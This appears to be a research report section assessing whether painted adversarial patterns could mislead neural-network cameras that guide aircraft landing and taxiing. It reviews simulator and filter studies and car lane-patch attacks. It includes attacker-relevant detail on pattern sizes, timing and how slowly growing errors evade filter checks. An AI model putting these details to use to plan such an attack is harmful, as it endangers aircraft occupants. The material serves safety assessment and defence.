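An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second is between 3,000 m and 300 m from its aiming point for about 39 seconds. A camera taking ten frames a second records about 386 frames in that time. Daedalean's camera takes six a second and records about 231. An attack has to cause errors in enough of those frames to change the flight, and early enough for the aircraft to respond.

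### The last 3 km of an approach

The table counts down to the aiming point, where a 3-degree glide path meets the ground. The last column gives the length a flat pattern at the aiming point would need to appear six pixels tall in the example camera's image. Six pixels is the apparent height of a 10 m pattern at 300 m, used here as a benchmark rather than a proven minimum.

| Distance | Height | Time left | Frames left at 10 per second | Pattern length for six pixels |
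|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 157 m | 43 s | 429 | 97 m |
| 2,000 m | 105 m | 29 s | 286 | 65 m |
| 1,160 m | 61 m (200 ft) | 17 s | 166 | 38 m |
| 1,000 m | 52 m | 14 s | 143 | 32 m |
| 300 m | 16 m | 4 s | 43 | 10 m |

On an instrument approach, the crew must go around at the decision height, commonly 200 ft, unless they can see the runway or its lights. About 17 seconds then remain before touchdown. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar descent rate for an airliner at 130 knots (67 metres per second), which takes about 42 seconds to reach the touchdown zone from 500 ft. A light aircraft flying half as fast would have twice as long.

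A 10 m pattern reaches the six-pixel benchmark with about 4 seconds left. Daedalean specified its guidance only until about 560 m from the runway, so on a 3-degree approach the pattern would reach six pixels after the guidance had ended. A pattern would have to be about 38 m long, nearly the length of an FAA threshold stripe, to reach the benchmark by 200 ft.

### Why one wrong frame seldom matters

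Landing systems commonly use a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. For a single quantity, such as the aircraft's sideways position, the calculation is:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1. It is small when the filter treats the measurement as much less certain than the prediction. Suppose *K* is 0.1 and an attack shifts the measured position 17 m to one side. One wrong frame moves the estimate by 1.7 m, and later correct frames bring it back. If the same error continues, the estimate is wrong by about 11 m after ten frames and 16 m after thirty frames (three seconds). A flickering error that appears in one frame in ten moves the estimate by about 1.7 m on average.

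Many filters also reject sudden jumps. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) describes one that tracks points on the runway from frame to frame. If a point appears far from its previous position, the filter ignores the reading and uses its prediction instead, so one bad frame would have no effect.

A steady or gradually growing error is much harder to reject. In the earlier example, an error that grew by 0.3 m per frame would never put the measurement more than 3 m from the prediction, but the error would reach 17 m in under six seconds. The attacker might not need precise timing to produce such an error, because a painted pattern grows in the image as the aircraft approaches and its effect could grow too.

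Averaging has the same weakness. If 100 frames have independent errors of about 5 m, their average is off by only about 0.5 m, but averaging removes none of a 5 m error that all the frames share.

Errors from real landing cameras persist from one frame to the next. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) ran a Kalman filter on data from one real approach. They had to space the measurements at least a second apart to bring the correlation between successive errors below a third of its maximum, which left only about 39 measurements from 386 frames. The filter roughly halved the uncertainty in each direction, but its estimate of the combined uncertainty across all three directions became unreliable.

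The gain can also change with the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), a paper on measuring that uncertainty, warns that a filter gives too much weight to bad vision measurements when their estimated uncertainty is too small. An attack that caused errors would therefore take effect faster if the network's estimated uncertainty stayed low.

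In research on cars, how long an attack must last depends on the type of error it causes. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) cites a finding that an attack which only hides an object must succeed in at least 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that an attack which replaces the correct detection with one slightly to the side can deflect a tracker after a single frame, with a success rate usually close to 100 per cent after three. The false detection gives the tracker a false velocity, so the track keeps moving the wrong way after the detections return to normal.

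A runway tracker has an advantage over a car tracker because runways don't move, so the software can compare their apparent motion with the aircraft's own. Later researchers also questioned whether one patch could reliably both hide the real detection and create the false one. Even so, the car result is a reason not to assume that every filter needs dozens of wrong frames before it fails.

### Errors that fit a possible position

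The corner check described earlier can also reject a wrong frame, unless the error fits another plausible position. In a test by Valentin and colleagues, the check clearly separated normal images from ones in which the far end of the runway appeared 184 m from its true position.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how large an error could pass such a check. They assume a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, ordinary errors of one pixel, and at most one badly misplaced corner. At 2 km, the error limit is more than 700 m along the approach path, and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, the limits fall to less than 140 m along the path, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. Using inertial sensors, which paint cannot affect, would therefore greatly reduce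 the error an attacker could cause without failing the check.

These limits don't cover a deliberate attack that moves several corners together. With only four corners, the method can monitor faults in just one, and Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently. They point out that the error limit would be infinite if the possible faults were unrestricted. More reference points, such as threshold markings, would help.

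Developers are still building tools to test such checks over a whole approach. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a simulator that produces continuous camera and inertial data, partly because rare visual failures are hard to reproduce safely in flight. They note that LARD and similar runway datasets consist mainly of separate images. Testing on separate images can show that a pattern fools a network, but not that the resulting error would survive a filter.

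### A 1-degree error at 1,000 m

If a pattern makes the system misjudge the aircraft's direction from the aiming point by 1 degree from 1,000 m away, the sideways error is 1,000 × tan 1°, or about 17 m. An autopilot correcting this imaginary error would move the aircraft about 17 m off the centreline. A runway 45 m wide extends 22.5 m to each side, so the middle of the aircraft would still be over the runway. If the main wheels were 4 m to either side of the middle, the wheels nearer the edge would be about a metre from it. On a runway 23 m wide, like the one on Daedalean's first test approach, the aircraft would miss the pavement.

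This assumes that the sideways error stays at 17 m. If the angular error stays at 1 degree instead, the sideways error shrinks to 5 m by 300 m and the autopilot steers back towards the centreline. To hold the aircraft 17 m off, the pattern would have to increase the angular error to 3.3 degrees by then.

The change an attack must cause in the network's output depends on how the system calculates its position. Moving every runway corner sideways by 62 pixels in the example camera's image looks like a 1-degree turn of the nose. If the system takes its heading from another instrument, it could treat that shift as a 17 m sideways error in position. If it uses the shape of the runway, the centreline would also have to appear to lean by about 18 degrees to produce the same error. A pattern that merely confuses the network is unlikely to cause such a specific change.

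### What made a simulated landing system fail

Shoouri and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how errors affect a complete camera-based landing system. They used the X-Plane flight simulator to land a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft, at Ann Arbor airport. A neural network found the runway, other software located points on it and calculated the aircraft's position, and a controller operated the throttle and control surfaces. The test was closed-loop, meaning the system's output steered the aircraft and so changed the camera's next images.

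The team used falsification, an automated search for conditions that make a system break its requirements. The search covered ordinary disturbances and starting errors, not attacks. It applied five requirements to the last 800 m before the runway:

- forward speed close to 1.3 times the stall speed
- sideways speed no more than about 1.5 metres per second
- no climbing, and a descent no steeper than twice the normal rate
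- sideways position within a 2-degree wedge around the centreline
- height within a band around the glide path, with 0.7 degrees of tolerance on its angle

The researchers first gave the controller the aircraft's true position and added errors to one measurement at a time. The controller tolerated sideways errors of up to 6.5 m and heading errors of up to 2.5 degrees. With larger errors, a search found a case where the aircraft exceeded the limit on sideways speed. The search tried only five samples for each error range, so a longer one might have found failures at smaller errors.

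When the aircraft started on the glide path and used the camera, the system met all five requirements, with an average sideways error of less than 0.3 m. When the system was given the aircraft's true position instead of the camera's estimate, the aircraft could start about 6 m to one side of the path or 7 m to the other and still meet the requirements. With the camera, those limits shrank to about 4 and 6 m. In the worst failures, the aircraft swung so severely that the runway left the camera's view and the system could no longer estimate its position.

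The 17 m error in the earlier example is more than twice what the controller tolerated. However, an aircraft could exceed the limit on sideways speed without missing the runway, and a slowly growing error might break no limit at all. With the values the team lists, the wedge still allows about 106 m of sideways error at the start of the runway, so an aircraft could meet that requirement and still miss the runway. None of the tests included wind or an adversarial pattern. They show that modest position errors can upset a landing controller, but not that an adversarial pattern could cause those errors.

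### Thirty pilots and a false glide path

On an aircraft with a crew, the pilots may also notice and correct a wrong position. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to attacks on radio-based systems. Each pilot flew a familiarisation flight in a simulator, then three more, each with a different attack: false collision warnings, false ground warnings and a false glide slope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway.

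The false glide slope led to a point about 2 km further along the runway, which put the aircraft 107 m too high throughout the approach. All 30 pilots noticed a problem. Twenty-six went around on the first approach, and four corrected their path by eye and landed. On average, the go-arounds began at 930 ft, about 1.1 miles from the touchdown zone.

The pilots could see the error by looking outside. A row of four lights beside the runway, called a precision approach path indicator (PAPI), appears as two white and two red to pilots on the correct path and as four white to pilots who are too high. Many of the pilots said everything had seemed normal until these lights came into view.

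This is good evidence that crews in clear conditions can catch a large guidance error when they have an independent way to check it. Pilots would also have such a check against a painted pattern, because it could mislead a network without hiding the runway from a person. A camera that needs daylight and clear air works mainly when pilots can also see well.

The result is weaker evidence about smaller errors. A PAPI shows whether an aircraft is too high or too low, but not whether it is 17 m to one side, and some small airfields don't have one. The participants also knew the study was about cyber attacks, which may have made them more suspicious. They flew alone with simplified controls, while an airliner has a second pilot to cross-check. Several said the attack would be harder to identify in poor visibility, and that a false path ending short of the runway would be much more dangerous.

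Without a pilot to notice the PAPI lights or distrust the guidance, an aircraft would need other sensors and software to detect the disagreement and start a go-around. The study tested neither. Its results are also somewhat encouraging for an attacker who only wants disruption. The false glide slope led to 26 go-arounds, and a false ground warning made 20 of the 30 pilots break off their first approach.

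### Two readings of the short window

The short window makes an attack harder because the pattern can affect only a few frames and the aircraft needs time to move. Shifting an aircraft 17 m sideways in the last 14 seconds takes a steady bank of only about 1 degree. Doing it in the last 4 seconds takes about 11 degrees, even if the aircraft starts banking instantly. A crew would probably notice such a bank close to the ground, and a well-designed autopilot would limit it. A 10 m pattern that first takes effect at 300 m is therefore unlikely to steer an airliner off the runway.

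The same window also leaves little time to recover. A crew that notices an error at a height of 200 ft has 17 seconds to respond, but a crew that notices it 300 m from the aiming point has 4 seconds. An aircraft descending at 3.7 metres per second loses about 7 m during a two-second delay, and jet engines can take several seconds to reach full thrust. A go-around is still possible at that point, but there is little margin for a slow or confused response.

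Height errors become dangerous sooner. At 300 m from touchdown, the aircraft is about 16 m above the ground. If the system overestimated the aircraft's height by 5 m and the autopilot corrected for it, the aircraft would touch down about 95 m early. A 15 m error would bring it down near the start of the runway. A separate height sensor can prevent this. Shoouri and colleagues found the camera's height estimates unreliable and added a barometer, which reduced the average height error from 0.69 m to 0.03 m.

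An attack is therefore more worrying if it begins at 1,000 m or more and continues without triggering a check. It would have time to get through the filter and move the aircraft gently, and the crew might notice it late. It would also need a pattern at least 32 m long by the six-pixel benchmark. Losing guidance completely in the last few seconds is less serious if a pilot can see the runway, or if inertial sensors can guide an automatic landing during that time.

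### Taxiing

An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a camera taking ten frames a second records 1,000 frames on the way. A single mark can affect only a small share of those frames. If it can affect the network from 50 metres to 5 metres ahead, the aircraft covers that range in 4.5 seconds, or 45 frames. A longer effect would require a long false line or a series of marks, either of which staff would notice more easily.

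Small errors have time to build up. If the system misjudges the aircraft's heading by 1 degree at that speed, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 0.17 metres per second. On a taxiway 15 m wide, an aircraft with its main wheels 4 m to either side of its centre has 3.5 m to spare on each side, so its wheels would reach the edge after about 20 seconds and 200 m. To keep the aircraft drifting, the attack would also have to hide its growing distance from the centreline.

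A taxiing aircraft can also stop, unlike one on approach. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would stop from 10 metres per second in 5 seconds and 25 metres. Stopping is therefore a sensible response whenever the camera disagrees with GPS or the airport map, although a stopped aircraft can block traffic and is in danger on an active runway. The likely damage from an attack is a wheel on the grass or a wingtip striking something, unless the aircraft strays onto an active runway.

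The landing roll, when the aircraft rolls along the runway after touchdown, is more like the approach because the aircraft cannot stop within a few seconds. At 70 metres per second, a 1-degree heading error makes it drift sideways at about 1.2 metres per second. The runway alignment aid that Paul and colleagues analysed would operate in this phase. Neither the Michigan study nor the pilot study covered taxiing or the landing roll, so the nearest evidence comes from tests on taxiing networks and whole-system tests on cars.

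## What has been tested on runway and taxi vision networks

Researchers have tested runway and taxi networks only by altering image files or running the networks in flight simulators. In one simulation, computed changes to the images steered an aircraft off a taxiway. In another, an ordinary painted marking led an aircraft off the runway without any attacker. No published test appears to have put a real pattern on a runway or taxiway in front of a moving aircraft.

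### Altered images

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, attacked networks trained on LARD, a public set of runway images. The networks estimate six values, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch and roll. The team altered the pixels of 2,221 synthetic images and 103 frames from real landings, using seven standard algorithms for increasing a network's error.

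An undefended network had an average error of 52.5 per cent on the altered synthetic images and 59.1 per cent on the altered real ones. The team's defence reduced these errors to 21.4 and 29.0 per cent, close to the defended network's 19.5 and 26.3 per cent on unaltered images. The defence combined training on altered images with federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared network without exchanging their data.

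The paper does not give the undefended network's error on unaltered images. Eight other methods trained on the same data had errors of 23 to 30 per cent on unaltered synthetic images, so the attacks may have roughly doubled the error. Li and colleagues don't report how much the attacks could change each pixel, and they don't convert the errors into metres. They used the same attack algorithms in training and testing, so the defence might not work against a new attack. Their main concern was someone slipping altered images into the training data, which doesn't require access to a runway.

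Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested a network that classifies pictures taken during taxiing as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these (*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024). The pictures came from real flights, but the team shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 85.3 per cent of the test images correctly.

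The researchers used formal verification, a mathematical method that either finds a change within a set limit that makes the network fail or proves that none exists. The next table covers the 1,097 correctly classified images for which the analysis finished in time. The limits are fractions of the full range from black to white, so 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

| Change allowed | Images with a harmful change | Images proved safe | Undecided |
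|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 325 | 235 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 829 | 14 | 254 |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 24 | 1,073 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 139 | 958 | 0 |

"Noise" here means the worst possible combination of small changes, with each pixel free to change separately. A brightness change shifts all the pixels by the same amount. This means 1,024 values can vary in the noise test but only one in the brightness test, which helps explain why noise was so much more harmful. A printed pattern would fall between the two, because it could change many pixels separately but only in one part of the image. Elboher and colleagues did not test printed patterns. Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products.

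Formal checks on networks that find the runway have produced much smaller limits. *VerifIoU* (2024) checked a runway detector trained on LARD against a brightness change of 0.002, about half a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, along a landing approach. In the worst frame, the method could guarantee only that the detector's box would overlap the true one by at least 34 per cent. This does not mean that anyone found a change that reduced the overlap that far, and the low guarantee may reflect the limits of the checking method as well as a weakness in the network. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), from Imperial College London and Boeing, also deals with such checks.

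In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe tested changes that a landing camera would encounter in flight. Besides the roll described earlier, they varied the contrast of 100 runway images. Combining up to 10 degrees of roll with contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal pushed the median position error past 1,000 m. They counted a missed runway as a 5,000 m error, so the high median could come from missed runways, misjudged aircraft positions, or both.

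Even on 1,000 unaltered images, the system's median position error was about 201 m. An attack that added the 17 m error from the previous section could be hard to distinguish from the system's ordinary errors.

Theau and Ducoffe left out attacks that insert local patches because a patch doesn't imitate camera motion. Their study is more useful as a warning that testing with a weak attack can make a system look much safer than it is. A standard search that follows the network's gradients, which show how small changes affect the output, often found smaller errors than random guessing did. In the combined test, its median error levelled off at about 500 m, while a broader search passed 1,000 m after two seconds of computing per image.

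### Steering an aircraft off a simulated taxiway

An error in a single image may have no effect on the aircraft, so the closed-loop tests are more informative. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) taxied a Cessna Caravan at 5 metres per second in the X-Plane simulator. A camera on the right wing took one image a second. The software shrank each image to 8 by 16 cells, as in the runway alignment aid described earlier, and a small network turned the cells into rudder commands.

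The controller worked well on unaltered images. In 400 runs that started up to 5 m from the centreline, the aircraft was 0.29 m from it on average after 20 seconds.

The researchers then looked for the smallest changes to the images that would drive the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. For each image, a search program chose left or right, and a verification program calculated the change that would turn the rudder furthest in that direction without altering any cell by more than a set limit. The search program then simulated what the aircraft did next and kept the sequences of changes that came closest to failure.

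| Largest change to any cell | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.027 | Aircraft stayed on the taxiway |
| 0.028 | Aircraft left after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Aircraft left after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Aircraft left after 11 images |

The smallest successful limit, 0.028, is about 7 steps out of 255. Pushing the aircraft steadily to the left worked at a limit of 0.04 but not at 0.035, where the search found that the attack had to turn the aircraft right first and then sharply left.

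Random changes were far less effective. The team tried 5,000 random changes to each image, with a limit of 0.035, and used whichever affected the rudder most. The aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centreline.

A simplified network shows why optimised changes have more effect than random ones. Suppose it adds up 128 equally important cells, each of which can change by one unit. An optimised change moves every cell in the harmful direction and shifts the total by 128. If each cell instead moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 11, the square root of 128. Even the best of 5,000 random attempts would shift it by only about 42, a third of the optimised effect.

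The computed changes darkened the lines along the edges of the taxiway, and they worked best when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its dashes. When the researchers replayed the attack from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap. An attacker using paint could choose a spot beside a gap, but real taxiway centrelines are normally continuous, so this weakness in the network would matter mainly on runways.

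This is the strongest evidence that deliberate image changes can steer an aircraft through a taxi network, but the attack would be very hard to reproduce with paint. It altered every cell, including those showing grass, and calculated a new change each second from the aircraft's current position. A mark on the ground stays the same and covers only some of the cells. Julian and colleagues suggested testing large skid marks, puddles and a real aircraft.

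*SAVER* (2024) reports a test of random noise on another version of the taxi network. The simulated aircraft started 5 m from the centreline and taxied for 100 m. It was required to get within 1 m of the line with at least 90 per cent probability, and it did not meet this requirement when every image contained noise. The requirement is much stricter than staying on the taxiway, so the result is compatible with the earlier test, in which random changes failed.

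### The Boeing and Berkeley tests of TaxiNet

Boeing originally built TaxiNet as an experimental system for a US defence research programme. Its network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for ordinary conditions that would make it fail. Boeing gave the team at the University of California, Berkeley, a working version without describing the training images, so they did not know in advance where its weaknesses might be.

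Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Each test was a 30-second run in X-Plane. The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, they gave it 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m and required it to stay there afterwards.

TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway entirely. Fremont and colleagues traced many of the failures to three conditions:

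- **Dim light.** The system consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning.
- **The aircraft's own shadow.** On clear afternoons, the shadow moved across the camera's view and performance became erratic. When the team switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared.
- **A runway intersection.** About 1,450 m along the runway, another runway crossed it and interrupted the centreline and edge markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered off the runway.

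To find out which part of the system was at fault, the team repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all the failures.

Retraining on new images covering a wider range of conditions raised the success rate to 82 or 83 per cent, depending on how the team sampled the images. The better of these two versions left the runway in 0.6 per cent of runs. A third version, trained on extra images from around the intersection, reached 86 per cent, but it still typically strayed several metres there and did worse than the other two elsewhere on the runway. The researchers called the 14 per cent failure rate "clearly not good enough" and described TaxiNet as a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

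These failures show that a taxi network can make dangerous errors without an attacker, but an attacker could not easily reproduce their causes. An attacker cannot control the daylight, and a dark shape painted on the runway would pass out of view within seconds, while the aircraft's shadow stays in view as the aircraft moves.

### Why the tyre mark result proves little

The same study included something closer to a physical attack. The researchers extended X-Plane to draw a tyre mark on the runway, and varied its position and appearance along with the weather and the time of day. They left the tyre mark out of the main tests because early experiments showed its effect on TaxiNet was "negligible".

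This result appears only in a footnote, without figures or the number of marks the team tried. It is reasonable evidence that ordinary tyre rubber did not disrupt this network, but it does not rule out that another mark could, because the researchers were not trying to design a harmful one. They adjusted a few properties of a realistic streak, whereas an attacker would adjust the whole pattern to increase the network's error. This difference can matter a great deal, as the taxi controller with 8 by 16 cells withstood random changes of up to 0.035 but failed under computed changes of 0.028.

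The colour of a mark could also matter, because that controller uses only the brightest sixteenth of the pixels in each cell. Black rubber that missed those pixels could have no effect on it, while a little white paint could still have a strong one. The version of TaxiNet in the tyre mark test may have processed its images differently.

The tyre mark result doesn't show whether an optimised mark would also fail. It might, because it would have to use the same limited area of runway, and the network might rely mainly on features that the mark doesn't cover.

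### A painted marking that did mislead TaxiNet

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) found a white marking that a version of TaxiNet mistook for the centreline. They used a simulated copy of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, US, and calculated all the starting positions and headings from which the system would take an aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline.

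One group of failures began about 110 m along the runway, with the aircraft to the right of the centreline and at an angle to it. The network steered towards a painted strip at the side of the runway and took the aircraft off the edge. The aircraft stayed on the runway when the researchers covered the strip in the image with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the strip was hard to see. The researchers then added the strip to night images at different brightnesses, and the error in the estimated position grew as the strip became brighter. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the strip caused the failures.

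Nobody had designed the strip to deceive a network, and the simulator drew it in correct perspective as the aircraft moved. The result therefore shows that a fixed, plain shape on the ground can mislead a taxi network for long enough to take an aircraft off a runway. An attacker might need only a white line where the network would confuse it with the centreline, rather than an intricate pattern.

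The failure depended on where the aircraft started, which an attacker might not control. The simulated aircraft also had no pilot, GPS or map as a check on the camera. Chakraborty and Bansal found that random testing needed 145 runs on average to produce this failure. At that rate, 100 random runs would miss it about half the time, so a short series of successful runs is weak evidence that no marking is dangerous.

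The researchers later extended the analysis to different times of day and cloud conditions in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024). The side strip misled the network again, but the aircraft's shadow and cloud made little difference. The Boeing and Berkeley team had found nearly the opposite about shadows. Several networks share the name TaxiNet, and a weakness in one may be absent from another. An attacker who practised on a public version could not assume that the same marking would work on a manufacturer's system.

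Chakraborty and colleagues also used the failures to build defences. They trained a second network to recognise images that lead to failures and hand control to a fallback system, and they retrained the original network on those images. A manufacturer could use the same approach to find and correct confusing markings before an attacker exploits them.

### How close the tests come to a real attack

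The table shows how well each test met the five conditions for a realistic attack. "Yes" means the test showed a change that met the condition, "partly" means it did so with an important limitation, and "no" means it did not. The access column shows whether an attacker could arrange the change at an airport.

| Test and change | Type | Access | Enough pixels | Changing views | Image degradation | Lasting effect |
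|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: altered pixels | Digital | No | No | No | No | No |
| Elboher and colleagues: noise, brightness, contrast | Digital | No | No | No | No | No |
| *VerifIoU*: noise and brightness | Digital | No | No | No | No | No |
| Theau and Ducoffe: roll and contrast | Digital | No | No | No | No | No |
| Julian and colleagues: computed changes to every image | Simulated | No | No | No | No | Yes |
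| *SAVER*: random noise | Simulated | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fremont and colleagues: light, shadow, intersection | Simulated | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fremont and colleagues: tyre mark | Simulated | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Chakraborty and Bansal: side strip | Simulated | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The digital tests get "no" for pixels because they changed the whole image, so they don't show what a pattern of limited size could do. The tyre mark gets "no" in four columns because it had no noticeable effect to measure. The side strip gets "partly" for access because the airport had painted it, whereas an attacker would have to add a similar one without staff noticing.

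The side strip has the only row without a "no". The researchers found it by systematically calculating where the system fails, not by designing an attack. The computed attacks provide the strongest evidence of deliberate deception, but they were not tested against any of the difficulties of a real airport.

### The missing test on a real runway

The closest recent work on vertiports, the landing sites planned for electric air taxis, does not test an attack on a landing pad detector. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) describes a helipad detector for air taxis and its performance in simulated lighting, but does not test an attack. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) warns that small, inconspicuous overlays could compromise an air taxi's cameras. Its evidence is a patch that hides aircraft from a detector for overhead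 images, which is a different task from finding a landing pad.

Geometry makes a vertiport an easier target than a runway. An air taxi descending vertically looks down on the pad, so foreshortening almost disappears. From 30 m up, a flat 1 m square would cover about 118 by 118 pixels in the example camera's image. On a runway approach, a flat 10 m square 300 m away covers about 118 by 6 pixels. The printed patches that researchers have filmed from balconies and drones are therefore more relevant to vertiports than to runways, although those tests targeted cars.

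Nobody has published a test of such an attack on a real runway or taxiway, so there is no measured success rate. The lack of a test does not show that the attack would fail, since showing that would require a test like the RAND team's in the desert.

There are ordinary reasons for the gap in published tests. Few aircraft carry these systems, manufacturers keep their networks private, and a test would require a closed runway or taxiway. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. This gap is no reason to assume that an attack would work, since patterns have often lost much of their effect when moved from simulation to a real camera.

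A useful first test could drive a truck over printed or painted markings on a closed taxiway. Airbus has already driven a similar vehicle, fitted with cameras and an airliner's controls, around airports. The test truck would need the same camera as the aircraft because, as Woo and Lee note, citing earlier research, differences in how cameras process images can strongly affect whether a patch works.

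## What tests on cars and drones show about aircraft

Researchers have tested printed patterns on real cars and flying drones. Some were commercial products whose neural networks the researchers could not inspect. How well the results apply to an aircraft depends on how closely the tests match its speeds, distances and viewing angles.

### A road patch that steers a car

Automated lane centring is the nearest road equivalent to following a taxiway line. A camera finds the lane lines and the software steers the car between them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a grey patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes the network detect bent lane lines. They attacked OpenPilot, a driving system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. OpenPilot is open source, so they had full knowledge of the network.

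The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, and began 7 m ahead of the car. The team inserted them digitally into 40 recorded drives on highways and local roads, then calculated how each wrong steering command would change the car's path and the next camera image. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m sideways on a highway, enough to reach the lane line, or 0.285 m on a local road. It had to do so within 2.5 seconds, the average driver reaction time. At least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

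Shorter patches were less effective, and the success rate fell to 66 per cent when the patch was 12 m long. A plain white line drawn in the same area succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the area was 36 m long, but only 2.5 per cent of the time when it was 12 m long.

Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and put OpenPilot's own camera in front of them on a tripod. The system produced a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees. In a separate test, they drove a Toyota Camry at 45 km/h and fed false lane positions directly into its software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The patch therefore still worked when printed, and false lane positions steered a real car, but neither test combined a full-size patch, a moving camera and a real road.

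In this attack, a dashboard camera about 1.3 m above the road sees the middle of the 36 m patch, 25 m ahead, 3 degrees below the horizontal. A normal glide path has the same angle, so a shallow viewing angle alone does not rule out an attack with a flat pattern. The difficulty on approach is distance. To show which phase of flight the attack resembles, the next table enlarges the whole road scene until the camera is as high as an aircraft's.

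| Camera position | Enlargement | Patch with the same appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.3 m up, 25 m from the patch | 1 | 5.4 × 36 m |
| Taxiing aircraft, 3 m up, 58 m away | 2.3 | 12 × 83 m |
| Landing aircraft, 16 m up, 300 m away | 12 | 65 × 430 m |
| Landing aircraft, 52 m up, 1,000 m away | 40 | 216 × 1,440 m |

These sizes assume that the cameras are equally sharp and that the networks need equally large patterns. A smaller patch might be enough, as some of the 12 m road patches were. Even so, the patch for a landing aircraft at 300 m would be wider than most runways, but the one for a taxiing aircraft would fit on a taxiway 15 m wide.

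Some real cars have followed false lines, but these were plain lines, not computed textures. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers from Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used white stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane on a road with no lane lines. On a taxiway, a false line would have to compete with the real centreline, except perhaps at a junction or where the paint has worn away.

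Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later studied what might stop such an attack. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, they simulated a newer version of OpenPilot with emergency braking and a human driver. They changed the network's output directly, using errors that earlier patches had caused, so they tested the safeguards, not the patches themselves. Sideways errors remained hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more of the accidents. Emergency braking worked best with an independent sensor.

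Another road-surface attack uses posters to make a network detect an object that isn't there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! (2025)* reports that the posters worked best 9 to 10 m from the camera. At shorter distances, part of the poster could be out of view, and at longer distances it covered too little of the image. A taxiing aircraft's camera also sees markings 9 to 10 m away, but a landing aircraft's camera doesn't until the aircraft is almost on the ground.

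### When a fooled network makes no difference to the drive

A pattern can fool a network in most images without changing what the vehicle does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with patterns from earlier research and filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often detectors missed each sign, then used those rates in a simulator with a complete driving system. The most effective pattern had an average success rate of 71 per cent, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

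The 71 per cent figure was misleading because it included distances beyond 20 m, where that detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either. The attack scored close to 100 per cent at those distances, but the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The same mistake could inflate the result of an attack on a runway detector if the test included images in which the detector misses the runway even without the attack.

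Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed patterns to work between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must start braking. With these patterns, the car ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of runs on average, and in every run at 35 mph against one of the detectors. The earlier patterns had failed largely because they worked at the wrong distances. An attacker could likewise design a runway pattern just for the part of the approach where an aircraft still has time to move off its path.

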